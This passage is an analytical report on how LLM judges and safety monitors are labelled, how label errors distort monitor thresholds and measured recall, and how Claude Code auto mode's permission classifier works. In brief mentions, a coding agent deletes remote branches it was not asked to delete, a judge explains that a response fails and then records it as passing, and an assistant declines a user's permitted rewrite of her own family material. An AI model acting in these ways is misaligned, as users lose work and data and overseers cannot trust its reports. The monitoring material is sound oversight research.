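Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured how often a response gets a high overall score despite missing part of the user's intent, using 30 tasks in travel, business and technical documentation. The complete prompt for each task states eight elements of the request, such as its purpose, audience and method. One prompt asks for a five-day guide to New York of 3,000 to 4,000 words, and specifies the kinds of tourist who will read it and their budget.

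Peng removed one element at a time, always keeping the topic, and gave the complete and reduced prompts to language models in Chinese, English and Japanese. This produced 2,880 outputs. A model judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the prompt was complete. It then scored every element as 0, 0.5 or 1 against the complete prompt, and Peng took a weighted average.

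Of the 634 English outputs with both scores, 58.6% got full marks overall but less than 0.8 for the elements, compared with 25.7% for Chinese. One output got a 5 even though the intended audience was entirely missing.

Most of these outputs came from prompts that lacked an element, so the model had to guess it, as an assistant must guess how firm the tenant wants her email to be. Peng counted an element as recoverable if its score stayed at 0.7 or higher after it was removed from the prompt. By this measure, a missing method was recoverable in 55% of cases, but a missing audience in only 16%.

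The judge also seems to have had less information when it gave the overall score, because Peng revealed details to it in stages. This may explain some of the 58.6%, and a single score given with the complete prompt might have caught more of the gaps.

Two research collaborators then scored 60 of the outputs themselves.

| Outputs | Number | Raters' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave 5 overall, under 0.8 for elements | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
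| Judge gave 5 overall, at least 0.9 for elements | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| From complete prompts | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 |
| Judge gave 3 or less overall | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Peng takes the gap of 1.88 points in the first row as confirmation that the judge overlooked real defects. But the raters also scored outputs from complete prompts a full point below the judge, so more than half of the gap may be due to the judge's general leniency. The difference between the first two rows is better evidence, because the raters scored outputs with missing elements about 0.8 points lower than outputs with few or none missing, while the judge gave both groups full marks.

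The two raters' overall scores had a kappa of 0.006, and their element scores had a correlation of 0.478. Peng concludes that scoring by element is more stable, but these statistics are not comparable. Kappa depends on how often the raters chose the same score, while correlation depends on whether they put the outputs in a similar order. If one rater always gave a point more than the other, the correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score.

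Scores bunched at the top of the scale also lower kappa. Lopsided labels had the same effect in *SameFact* (2026), a set of safety tests. Two annotators agreed on 96% of judgments, but kappa was low or zero on several questions.

But the raters' overall scores look unreliable. One rater gave an average of 4.20 to the outputs from complete prompts and 2.40 to the group the judge scored lowest. The other gave both groups an average of 3.60, so a difference in strictness can't explain their disagreement.

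Peng does use the same statistic to compare the raters with the judge. The correlation was 0.695 for element scores and 0.251 for overall scores. Even this comparison is biased towards element scores, because the judge gave 49 of the 60 outputs an overall score of 5 and so hardly distinguished between them. Peng also created the prompting framework behind the study and co-founded a company that develops software for it. Overall scores could plausibly hide missing elements, but the 58.6% is not an estimate of how often this happens with ordinary requests.

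### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

The wording of a question can change agreement even when the label is always yes or no. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, each with different instructions. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
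|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Expected chance agreement is between 67% and 72% in every group, so lopsided labels can't explain the difference in agreement. The detailed guidelines increased agreement. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for an opinion, presumably because people relied on their own views for whatever it left out.

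The effect might be smaller on ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and recruited equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement.

They recommend that developers choose deliberately between asking annotators for their opinions and giving them a rule to follow. Opinions suit a survey of what people find hateful, while a rule suits a company that wants to enforce its own content policy, because the policy defines the right answer.

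Intent fidelity doesn't quite fit either approach. The developer isn't trying to survey annotators' tastes, and a guideline can be wrong about what the tenant wanted.

### Checking features or giving a verdict

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels differ when annotators check for particular features and when they decide for themselves whether a rule was broken. They used invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum, with 2,000 images or pieces of text for each setting.

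Some participants did not see the rule and marked whether an item had each of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers recorded a violation if a participant marked any of the three. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

Checking features produced more violations in all four settings. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

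Some of this difference could arise because errors on separate features accumulate. A participant who wrongly marks each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, will record a false violation for about 14% of harmless items. But people judging the rule also marked 11 of the 12 features less often, so they seem to have applied a higher standard. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Telling the feature-checkers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

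The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts. Models trained on the feature labels wrongly reported more violations and were less accurate overall. The drop in accuracy was about as large as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels would cause.

A rubric for intent fidelity could have the same effect. An annotator asked whether the shortened email leaves out information from the draft would have to say yes, since it is a third of the length. If she were asked instead whether it let the tenant down, she might object only to the missing deadline. A monitor trained on answers to the first question would probably flag many good summaries. The effect may be weaker here than in the experiment, because failing a chatbot's response doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

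Model judges can also be strict about individual criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with expert annotators on research plans. When the experts found that a plan had failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The judges were less likely than the experts to mark a criterion as met, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently.

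### When judges read the same text differently

Röttger and colleagues' guidelines dealt with a single question, but a developer's specification for an assistant covers far more, and its principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three model judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The judges decided whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

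Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers had generated the requests to force a choice between two worthwhile values, so the judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests.

Claude was the strictest judge overall, but this strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If the agreement rates treat each response as either flagged or not, about 10% of the responses were flagged by o3 but passed by Claude.

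In one case, a user asked the assistant to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis so she could share it with friends. The assistant declined and suggested sharing the original. Gemini judged this compliant because the specification allows an assistant to push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude judged it non-compliant because the specification also allows users to transform their own material. Neither passage establishes which should take priority. The researchers verified that most disagreements came from different interpretations like these rather than from oversights.

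These differences can change the results substantially. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most in their responses, the judges found, by majority vote, that all five models had broken the specification 9.7% of the time. When a flag from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

Labellers seem to agree more when they check for one named fault. In *EUDAIMONIA*, where each item paired a response with a specific violation, two annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This is only a loose comparison with the specification test, because the responses and labellers were different. But it suggests that lengthening a rubric won't necessarily make labels more consistent. A clear rule for cases where two principles conflict would probably help more.

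### Checklists for individual prompts

A checklist written for the tenant's request can mention a Friday deadline, unlike a general rubric for shortening emails. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues had a language model write a separate checklist for each instruction.

Checklists can make model judges much more consistent with each other. *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that yes-or-no checklists improved average agreement among 12 judges by 0.45. The effect of checklists on the judges' agreement with people is less clear.

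In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight model judges. On 885 pairs of responses, six of the eight judges agreed least with people's choices when they had no checklist. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

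The judges also scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Using checklists selectively made no significant difference on this task in any of the 48 combinations. The human scores used for comparison were not very reliable either, since the correlation between experts was only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones.

Furuhashi and colleagues examined checklist items that had lowered a judge's agreement with people. They considered more than 85% of these items usable, and 77% of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. People may therefore list a criterion as important but give it little weight in their overall scores. If so, removing the item would improve agreement but could make the labels less valid.

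Huynh, Shelby and colleagues used the same 250 responses in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). Experts had given each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about individual parts of the instruction. The researchers compared the experts' scores with a model judge's scores, and the experts' answers with the model's answers, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

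| Judge's task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| All yes-or-no questions in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each yes-or-no question in its own prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 |

Judges' answers matched the experts' much better when the judges answered each question separately. When all the questions were in one prompt, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". Separate answers still matched the experts slightly less well than an overall score did, though yes-or-no answers contain many ties and may be harder to rank.

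The experts' overall scores correlated with their share of "yes" answers at a tau of only 0.534. Counting "yes" answers treats every part of an instruction as equally important, but an expert giving an overall score can decide that one failure ruins the response. A checklist that scored the landlord email 3 out of 4 would have the same weakness.

Huynh and colleagues also tested rubrics for student essays. GPT-4o usually agreed more closely with human raters when it was asked about individual qualities, such as word choice, in separate questions with added examples and background. Splitting up the overall judgment helped most on the essay task with the most complicated original rubric.

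Another common change is to remove partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, found that agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro F1, rose from between 0.53 and 0.57 to between 0.72 and 0.76 when each criterion was marked as met or not met instead of on three levels. But random guessing on an even mix of labels would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. Most of the improvement could therefore come from having fewer options, and the change also discards the difference between a half-met criterion and one that the response ignored.

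### A rubric that omits what the user wanted

Rubrics can raise agreement by leaving out what the user cared about, which is the most serious objection to them. Suppose 20 of 100 shortened emails have lost a deadline that the sender needed, and the rubric covers only length, tone and grammar. Annotators who apply it perfectly will agree on every email and be wrong about those 20. If they instead answered an open question and each was right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they would be just as accurate, but any two would agree on only 68% of emails. A majority vote of three would then be right about 90% of the time, whereas adding annotators who use the rubric would not correct any of the 20 errors.

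Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria bring model judges' labels closer to people's. They had five judges apply existing rubrics, identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, and asked one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, to rewrite those criteria. For comparison, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria, and they gave it no human labels at any point.

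On summaries of news articles, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069, while rewriting the other criteria had little effect. Agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On health conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

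The likely reason is that an unclear criterion has several possible meanings, and the model rewriting it could not know which one the experts meant. Whichever meaning it chose, the judges would agree more. Discussion had a similar effect on Chu and colleagues' annotators, who reached near-perfect agreement without getting much closer to the users' views. Han and Kim's result is limited because expert ratings are noisy, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

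They also found that judges can agree on a wrong label. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail, then recorded the criterion as met.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that an open question doesn't avoid omissions. Annotators without a rubric still apply their own standards, which nobody else can see. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let other people review and challenge the view behind the labels. The tenant could read a four-item checklist and notice that it doesn't mention Friday. A developer can also keep the overall question alongside the criteria. If annotators pass an email on every criterion but still think it failed the user,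 the rubric is probably missing something.

Adding items to a checklist helps as long as someone knows what to add. A third party writing the checklist has to infer the user's intent, just as an annotator does. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) cites earlier work in which people wrote down the intent behind the same recorded session. Their descriptions matched in only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions.

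Breaking an intent into parts is more useful once someone has stated it. *Bi-Fact* (Caduri, Efros and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of written intents, such as "book a business-class flight to Paris" and "book a flight to Paris". The method splits each intent into facts and checks whether the other intent supports them. Its verdicts on whether two intents matched had a kappa of 0.508 with human verdicts, compared with 0.395 for a model that judged each intent as a whole. Some of this advantage may come from calibration, because Caduri and colleagues tuned the cut-off on a small part of the data.

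Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then deciding what those criteria should mean from a small set of human labels or the original instructions. For intent fidelity, those labels should come from users where possible. Before the tenant sees the shortened email, a developer could show her a draft checklist and ask what the checklist leaves out.

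## What wrong labels do to a monitor's threshold

Even careful annotators with a good rubric get some labels wrong. If a developer trains or tests a monitor on those labels, the errors affect the monitor's threshold, the score above which it flags a response. Because violations are usually rare, label errors that look negligible can move the threshold a long way.

### How developers set a threshold

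The developer sets the monitor's threshold using its scores on labelled responses. To catch 80% of violations, they set it so that 80% of the responses labelled as violations score above it. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless responses, they set it so that only 1% of the responses labelled harmless score above it.

If the score is a probability, the developer can instead set the threshold by comparing how bad each kind of error is. For instance, when missing a violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. This rule also depends on labels, because the monitor learned its probabilities from them.

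### One percent of labels wrong

Suppose an assistant has given 100,000 responses, of which 1% are violations (the base rate, $p$). Labellers mislabel 1% of harmless responses as violations (error rate $a$) and 20% of violations as harmless (error rate $b$). The monitor has a true recall $R$ of 90% and a true false-positive rate $F$ of 1%. For now, assume that the monitor is no more likely to make a mistake on a response that the labellers got wrong.

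| | Labelled a violation | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 800 (720 flagged) | 200 (180 flagged) | 1,000 (900 flagged) |
| Harmless | 990 (10 flagged) | 98,010 (980 flagged) | 99,000 (990 flagged) |
| Total | 1,790 (730 flagged) | 98,210 (1,160 flagged) | 100,000 (1,890 flagged) |

Almost 99% of the labels are right, but 990 of the 1,790 responses labelled as violations are harmless. There are 99,000 harmless responses and only 1,000 real violations, so mislabelling 1% of the harmless responses produces more violation labels than the real violations do.

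The developer sees only the bottom row. The monitor flagged 730 of the 1,790 labelled violations, so its measured recall is 41%. In general, the observed recall and false-positive rate are

$$R_{\text{obs}} = \frac{p(1-b)R + (1-p)aF}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

$$F_{\text{obs}} = \frac{pbR + (1-p)(1-a)F}{pb + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic against an imperfect one. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives equivalent formulas in terms of patient numbers.

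| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 41% |
| Precision (share of flagged responses that are violations) | 48% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The monitor performs much better than its scores against the wrong labels indicate. Recall is understated the most because it is the share of labelled violations that the monitor flags, and more than half of those violations are harmless responses that a good monitor should not flag.

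### Chasing a target

Now suppose the developer insists on a measured recall of 80%, or 1,432 of the 1,790 labelled violations. Only 800 of the 1,790 are real, so even a monitor that caught all of them would also have to flag 632 of the 990 mislabelled harmless responses. Nothing distinguishes these from other harmless responses, so the developer would have to lower the threshold until the monitor flagged about 64% of all harmless responses. That would produce roughly 63,000 false alarms, even though the monitor's recall on real violations was already above 80%.

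A strict limit on false alarms has the opposite effect. If the developer allows a measured false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor can flag only 98 of the responses labelled harmless. But 200 real violations are mislabelled this way, and catching one counts as a false alarm. Even a monitor that never flagged a truly harmless response could catch only 49% of violations within this limit.

### What the monitor learns from the labels

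A monitor trained on these labels learns to predict whether a labeller would call a response a violation. If the true probability of a violation is $\eta$, a well-fitted monitor reports

$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-b)\eta + a(1-\eta) = a + (1-a-b)\eta$$

With the error rates in the example, this is $0.01 + 0.79\eta$. When the monitor outputs 50%, the true probability of a violation is 62%. Because labellers miss one in five violations, the monitor outputs only 80% for a certain violation. A developer who cautiously set the threshold at 85% would therefore never see a flag.

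*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows how to move the threshold to compensate for wrong labels. To flag every response that is more likely than not to be a violation, the developer should set the threshold at $(1-b+a)/2$, which is 40.5% here. If the two error rates were equal, the threshold could stay at 50%.

### Why the ranking can survive

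The reported probability rises with the true one as long as $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1. A monitor trained on enough of these labels therefore ranks responses in the same order as one trained on perfect labels. If reviewers have time for 1,000 responses a week, the developer can send them the 1,000 with the highest scores without knowing the error rates. However, the developer can't use the labels to estimate how many violations are among the remaining responses.

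Label errors also preserve comparisons between monitors, at least with enough data. Menon and colleagues prove this for AUC, the chance that a random violation outscores a random harmless response. If $w_1$ is the share of violation labels that are wrong and $w_0$ is the share of harmless labels that are wrong, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{obs}} = (1 - w_1 - w_0)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{w_1 + w_0}{2}$$

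In the example, $w_1$ is 55% and $w_0$ is 0.2%. A perfect monitor would have a measured AUC of only 0.72, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.68. The better monitor still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.04, so the developer needs more labelled cases to detect the difference.

Menon and colleagues show that the threshold that minimises the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate is the same whether the labels are noisy or clean, and that this is essentially the only measure whose best threshold stays the same. Here that threshold would flag every response with more than a 1% chance of being a violation, which is probably too many for people to review. For most other goals, a developer's monitor can rank responses well and still have a badly placed threshold. Similarly, Bodhwani and colleagues found that satisfaction was a poor bar for accepting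 agents even though their judge ranked agents well.

### Errors bunched in ambiguous cases

The formulas assume that labellers are equally likely to mislabel any harmless response. In practice, labellers rarely mark a plainly fine response as a failure, and their mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous requests, which a monitor is also likely to struggle with.

Suppose the 990 wrongly failed responses and the monitor's 990 false alarms all come from the same group of 1,980 borderline responses. The labellers and the monitor each wrongly fail half of the group, independently, so they both wrongly fail 495 of the same responses. The overall error rates haven't changed, but the monitor now flags 1,215 of the 1,790 labelled violations instead of 730. Measured recall rises from 41% to 68%, and measured precision rises to 64%, compared with a true precision of 48%.

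The ranking can also fail if annotators miss one kind of violation more often than others. Suppose they never notice when a shortened email has lost its deadline. A monitor trained on their labels will score the landlord email below emails with much smaller faults that annotators do notice. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking is preserved under many kinds of noise that vary from case to case, but consistently missing lost deadlines reverses it.

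### When the judge and the monitor make the same mistakes

A monitor can look better than it is when it misses the same violations as the labeller. Suppose a model judge labels 800 of 1,000 violations correctly and never labels a harmless response as a violation. The monitor catches 900 of the violations, including all 800 that the judge labelled correctly. Its measured recall is then 100%, although its true recall is 90%, because the judge labelled the 100 violations it missed as harmless.

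The results look even better if the judge shares the monitor's mistakes on harmless responses. For example, if the judge wrongly fails exactly the 990 harmless responses that the monitor flags, measured recall is still 100% and measured precision rises to 95%, although more than half of the monitor's flags are false alarms.

Partial overlap also inflates recall. When the judge never fails a harmless response, and $\rho$ is the correlation between its detections and the monitor's among real violations, measured recall is

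$$R_{\text{obs}} = R + \rho\sqrt{R(1-R)\,\frac{b}{1-b}}$$

For the monitor in the example, a correlation of 0.4 raises measured recall from 90% to 96%. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a larger effect. A test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when the reference test finds only half of the cases and the correlation is again 0.4.

Correlations of that size are realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found error correlations between pairs of judges ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Those figures cover all errors on a different labelling task, so they are only a rough guide to how often a judge and a monitor would miss the same violations.

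*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a stronger judge may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that a strong monitor also makes.

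Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Switching to a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. The paper couldn't determine whether the cause was literal reading, unstated conventions, similar training or disagreement among the human raters.

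Statistical models cannot detect these errors from the labels alone. Three yes-or-no labellers produce only eight combinations of labels, but a full model would have to estimate thirteen values from them (the base rate, six accuracy rates and six correlations). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that such a model has no unique solution unless the researcher assumes that some of the errors are independent. A developer who assumes this about the judge and the monitor cannot then use the model to check whether their errors are correlated.

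### Checking some responses again

A developer can ask someone more reliable, ideally the users who made the requests, to relabel some of the responses. Relabelling all 1,890 flagged responses shows that 900 are violations, which gives the monitor's true precision. It doesn't measure recall, because the violations that the monitor missed are all among the unflagged responses.

If errors are independent, the best place to look for violations the monitor missed is among the 1,060 responses that it passed but labellers called violations. This group contains 80 of the 100 missed violations. If the developer relabelled this group and the flagged responses, 2,950 in all, they would find 980 of the 1,000 violations and estimate recall at 92%.

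This shortcut fails completely when the judge and the monitor miss the same violations, because none of them is labelled a violation. Only a sample that includes unflagged responses labelled harmless could reveal them. The sample has to be large, because only about one unflagged response in 1,000 is a violation. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about two, with a 13% chance of containing none. If it contained two, the monitor's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. With 20 violations in a sample of 20,000, the range would narrow to about 86% to 94%.

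The developer can save some of this work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, then giving those responses less weight in the estimate. This works well for violations that scored just under it, but does little for those with very low scores, which are mixed in with tens of thousands of ordinary responses.

### Correcting for known error rates

Relabelled responses also give estimates of the error rates $a$ and $b$. With these, the developer can work back from the share of responses labelled as violations, $q$, to the true base rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, for screening tests:

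$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

In the example, this is (0.0179 − 0.01) / 0.79, which is exactly 1%. The same correction works on the flagged responses alone. Labellers called 38.6% of them violations, and the correction raises this to 47.6%, or 900 responses. Dividing 900 by the corrected total of 1,000 violations gives the monitor's true recall of 90%.

The correction is easy to calculate but unreliable when violations are rare. Suppose the developer estimates $a$ by relabelling 1,000 harmless responses and finds that 10 had been wrongly failed. The true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected base rate could be from zero to about 1.6%. If the estimate of $a$ were 2%, the corrected base rate would be negative.

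*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections of this kind on simulated medical tests. An equivalent correction for recall worked well when the two tests' errors were independent, but it could give impossible answers when fewer than 10% of patients had the disease. When 1% or 2% had it, the average corrected recall was in the trillions. The correction also failed when the tests' errors were clearly correlated.

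A developer can tell that something is wrong when the correction gives an impossible answer, but if the judge and the monitor share errors, the answer can be wrong and still look plausible. For example, if they miss the same violations but make independent mistakes on harmless responses, the corrected estimate of the monitor's recall is about 100% instead of 90%.

### Correcting a model judge

Researchers have recently applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to model judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The paper used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and its confidence intervals account for the uncertainty in the rates. It acknowledges that the correction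 assumes the error rates are the same for all the pairs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give confidence intervals for corrected scores and a rule for dividing up the relabelling. In the worked example, the developer would follow this rule by checking about 12 harmless responses for every violation, because most of the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from uncertainty about $a$.

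A developer with a fixed number of human labels could use them to correct a judge, or could ignore the judge and count the violations among the labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to give the more precise estimate. A judge must be even more accurate when violations are rare. By the paper's formula, at a base rate of 1%, it would have to be right on slightly more than 99% of both violations and harmless responses.

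Error rates estimated on one assistant may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind.

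The correction made things worse because the judge was much poorer at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. For Gemma's answers, $1-a-b$ was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. Fiedler recommends reporting $1-a-b$ separately for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion when it is low or differs between models. A developer who updates an assistant should re-estimate the error rates before reusing an old correction.

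### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that avoids estimating $a$ and $b$. The developer carefully relabels a random sample, measures how far the original labels overstate or understate the result there, and subtracts the difference from the result for all the responses. For example, if the original labels mark 1.79% of the sample as violations and the careful labels mark 1.00%, the developer subtracts 0.79 percentage points from the overall rate. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the original labels are, even when their errors are concentrated in ambiguous cases.

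Bad labels still cost precision. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can do worse than the careful labels alone, and adds a weight, $\lambda$, that controls how much the cheap labels count:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the violation rate among the careful labels, and $q_{\text{all}}$ and $q_{\text{sample}}$ are the violation rates among the cheap labels, overall and in the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap labels. In the worked example, the best value is about 0.44.

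Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the relabelled cases are a random sample. The table applies their formulas to the worked example, assuming unlimited cheap labels.

| Method of estimating the base rate | Relabelled responses needed for equal precision |
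|---|---|
| Careful labels alone | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 1,850 |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 1,200 |
| PPI++ | About 650 |

Only PPI++ gives a better estimate than using the relabelled responses alone. But the margin of error in all four rows is about 0.6 percentage points around a base rate of 1%, so a useful estimate would need many more relabelled responses.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the relabelled sample to be random. Suppose the developer relabels equal numbers of violations and harmless responses to get enough violations. The judge would label 40.5% of that sample as violations, when the true share is 50%. Prediction-powered inference would then add the 9.5-point difference to the judge's overall violation rate and estimate that 11.3% of all responses are violations. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 1%, because it uses separate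 error rates for violations and harmless responses. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The better choice depends on whether the developer is more confident that the sample is random or that the judge's error rates are stable.

### Thresholds adjusted for noise

These corrections estimate rates, but a developer can also correct the threshold directly. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) does this for Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the more serious kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible.

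Suppose missed violations are the more serious error, and the developer wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than 5%. With correct labels, this takes at least 59 violations. If the threshold is just below the lowest score among them, there is a 4.8% chance ($0.95^{59}$) that the monitor misses more than 5% of violations in general. With more violations, the developer can raise the threshold and let a few of them score below it.

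Wrong labels make this procedure far too cautious. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, 15% of the cases labelled as the serious class belong to the other class. A threshold that seems to have a serious error rate of 5% really has a rate of about 0.6%. The rate of the other error is about 70%, compared with 36% if the serious error rate were really 5%.

Their correction estimates the true miss rate at each possible threshold. In the notation of the worked example, it is

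$$1 - R = (1 - R_{\text{obs}}) - \frac{w_1}{1 - w_1 - w_0}\,(R_{\text{obs}} - F_{\text{obs}})$$

The monitor's measured miss rate is 59.2%. To correct it, the developer subtracts 1.24 times the gap between the monitor's measured recall and its measured false-positive rate. This amounts to 49.2 points, so the true miss rate is 10%. The developer can then choose the highest threshold whose corrected miss rate is within the limit, with an allowance for sampling error.

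Yao and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, deliberately mislabelling some of those used for training. They treated flagging a legitimate email as spam as the serious error and set a 10% limit on its rate. The correction reduced the share of spam missed from between 15% and 31%, depending on the type of classifier, to between 12% and 23%. The corrected classifiers exceeded the error limit in 8% to 10% of runs, within the 10% of runs the researchers had allowed.

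The method needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and if that estimate is too high, the method can exceed its limit on serious errors. Yao and colleagues ran a simulation in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. With the largest sample, the method exceeded the limit in 46% of runs when they set the estimate to 7%, but in only 0.5% when they set it to 3%. Even an unbiased estimate is risky, since it will often be too high by chance. A developer should therefore use an estimate that is probably too low and accept some extra false alarms.

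## How two monitors of coding agents were labelled and tested

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors on coding agents, assistants that carry out commands and change files as well as write text. An agent that misreads a request can do damage. For example, one of Anthropic's agents misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on shared code) from a remote server. Such incidents are rare, so neither company can easily collect labelled examples.

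### What auto mode counts as a violation

By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests, and over time they stop reading them closely. Auto mode hands most of the decisions to a classifier, a Claude model with a fixed prompt. It checks whether an action is of a dangerous kind, such as deleting data irreversibly or sending it outside the company, and whether the user authorised it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

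In the prompt, Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier is also told to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

Under such a rubric, an action can be a violation even if the user would have welcomed it. Suppose the tenant's assistant shortened her email, kept the deadline and then sent it to the landlord. She was going to send it anyway, but she had asked only for a shorter version. Auto mode also ignores most failures of intent fidelity, since dropping a deadline from an email isn't dangerous by its definition.

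### Three test sets

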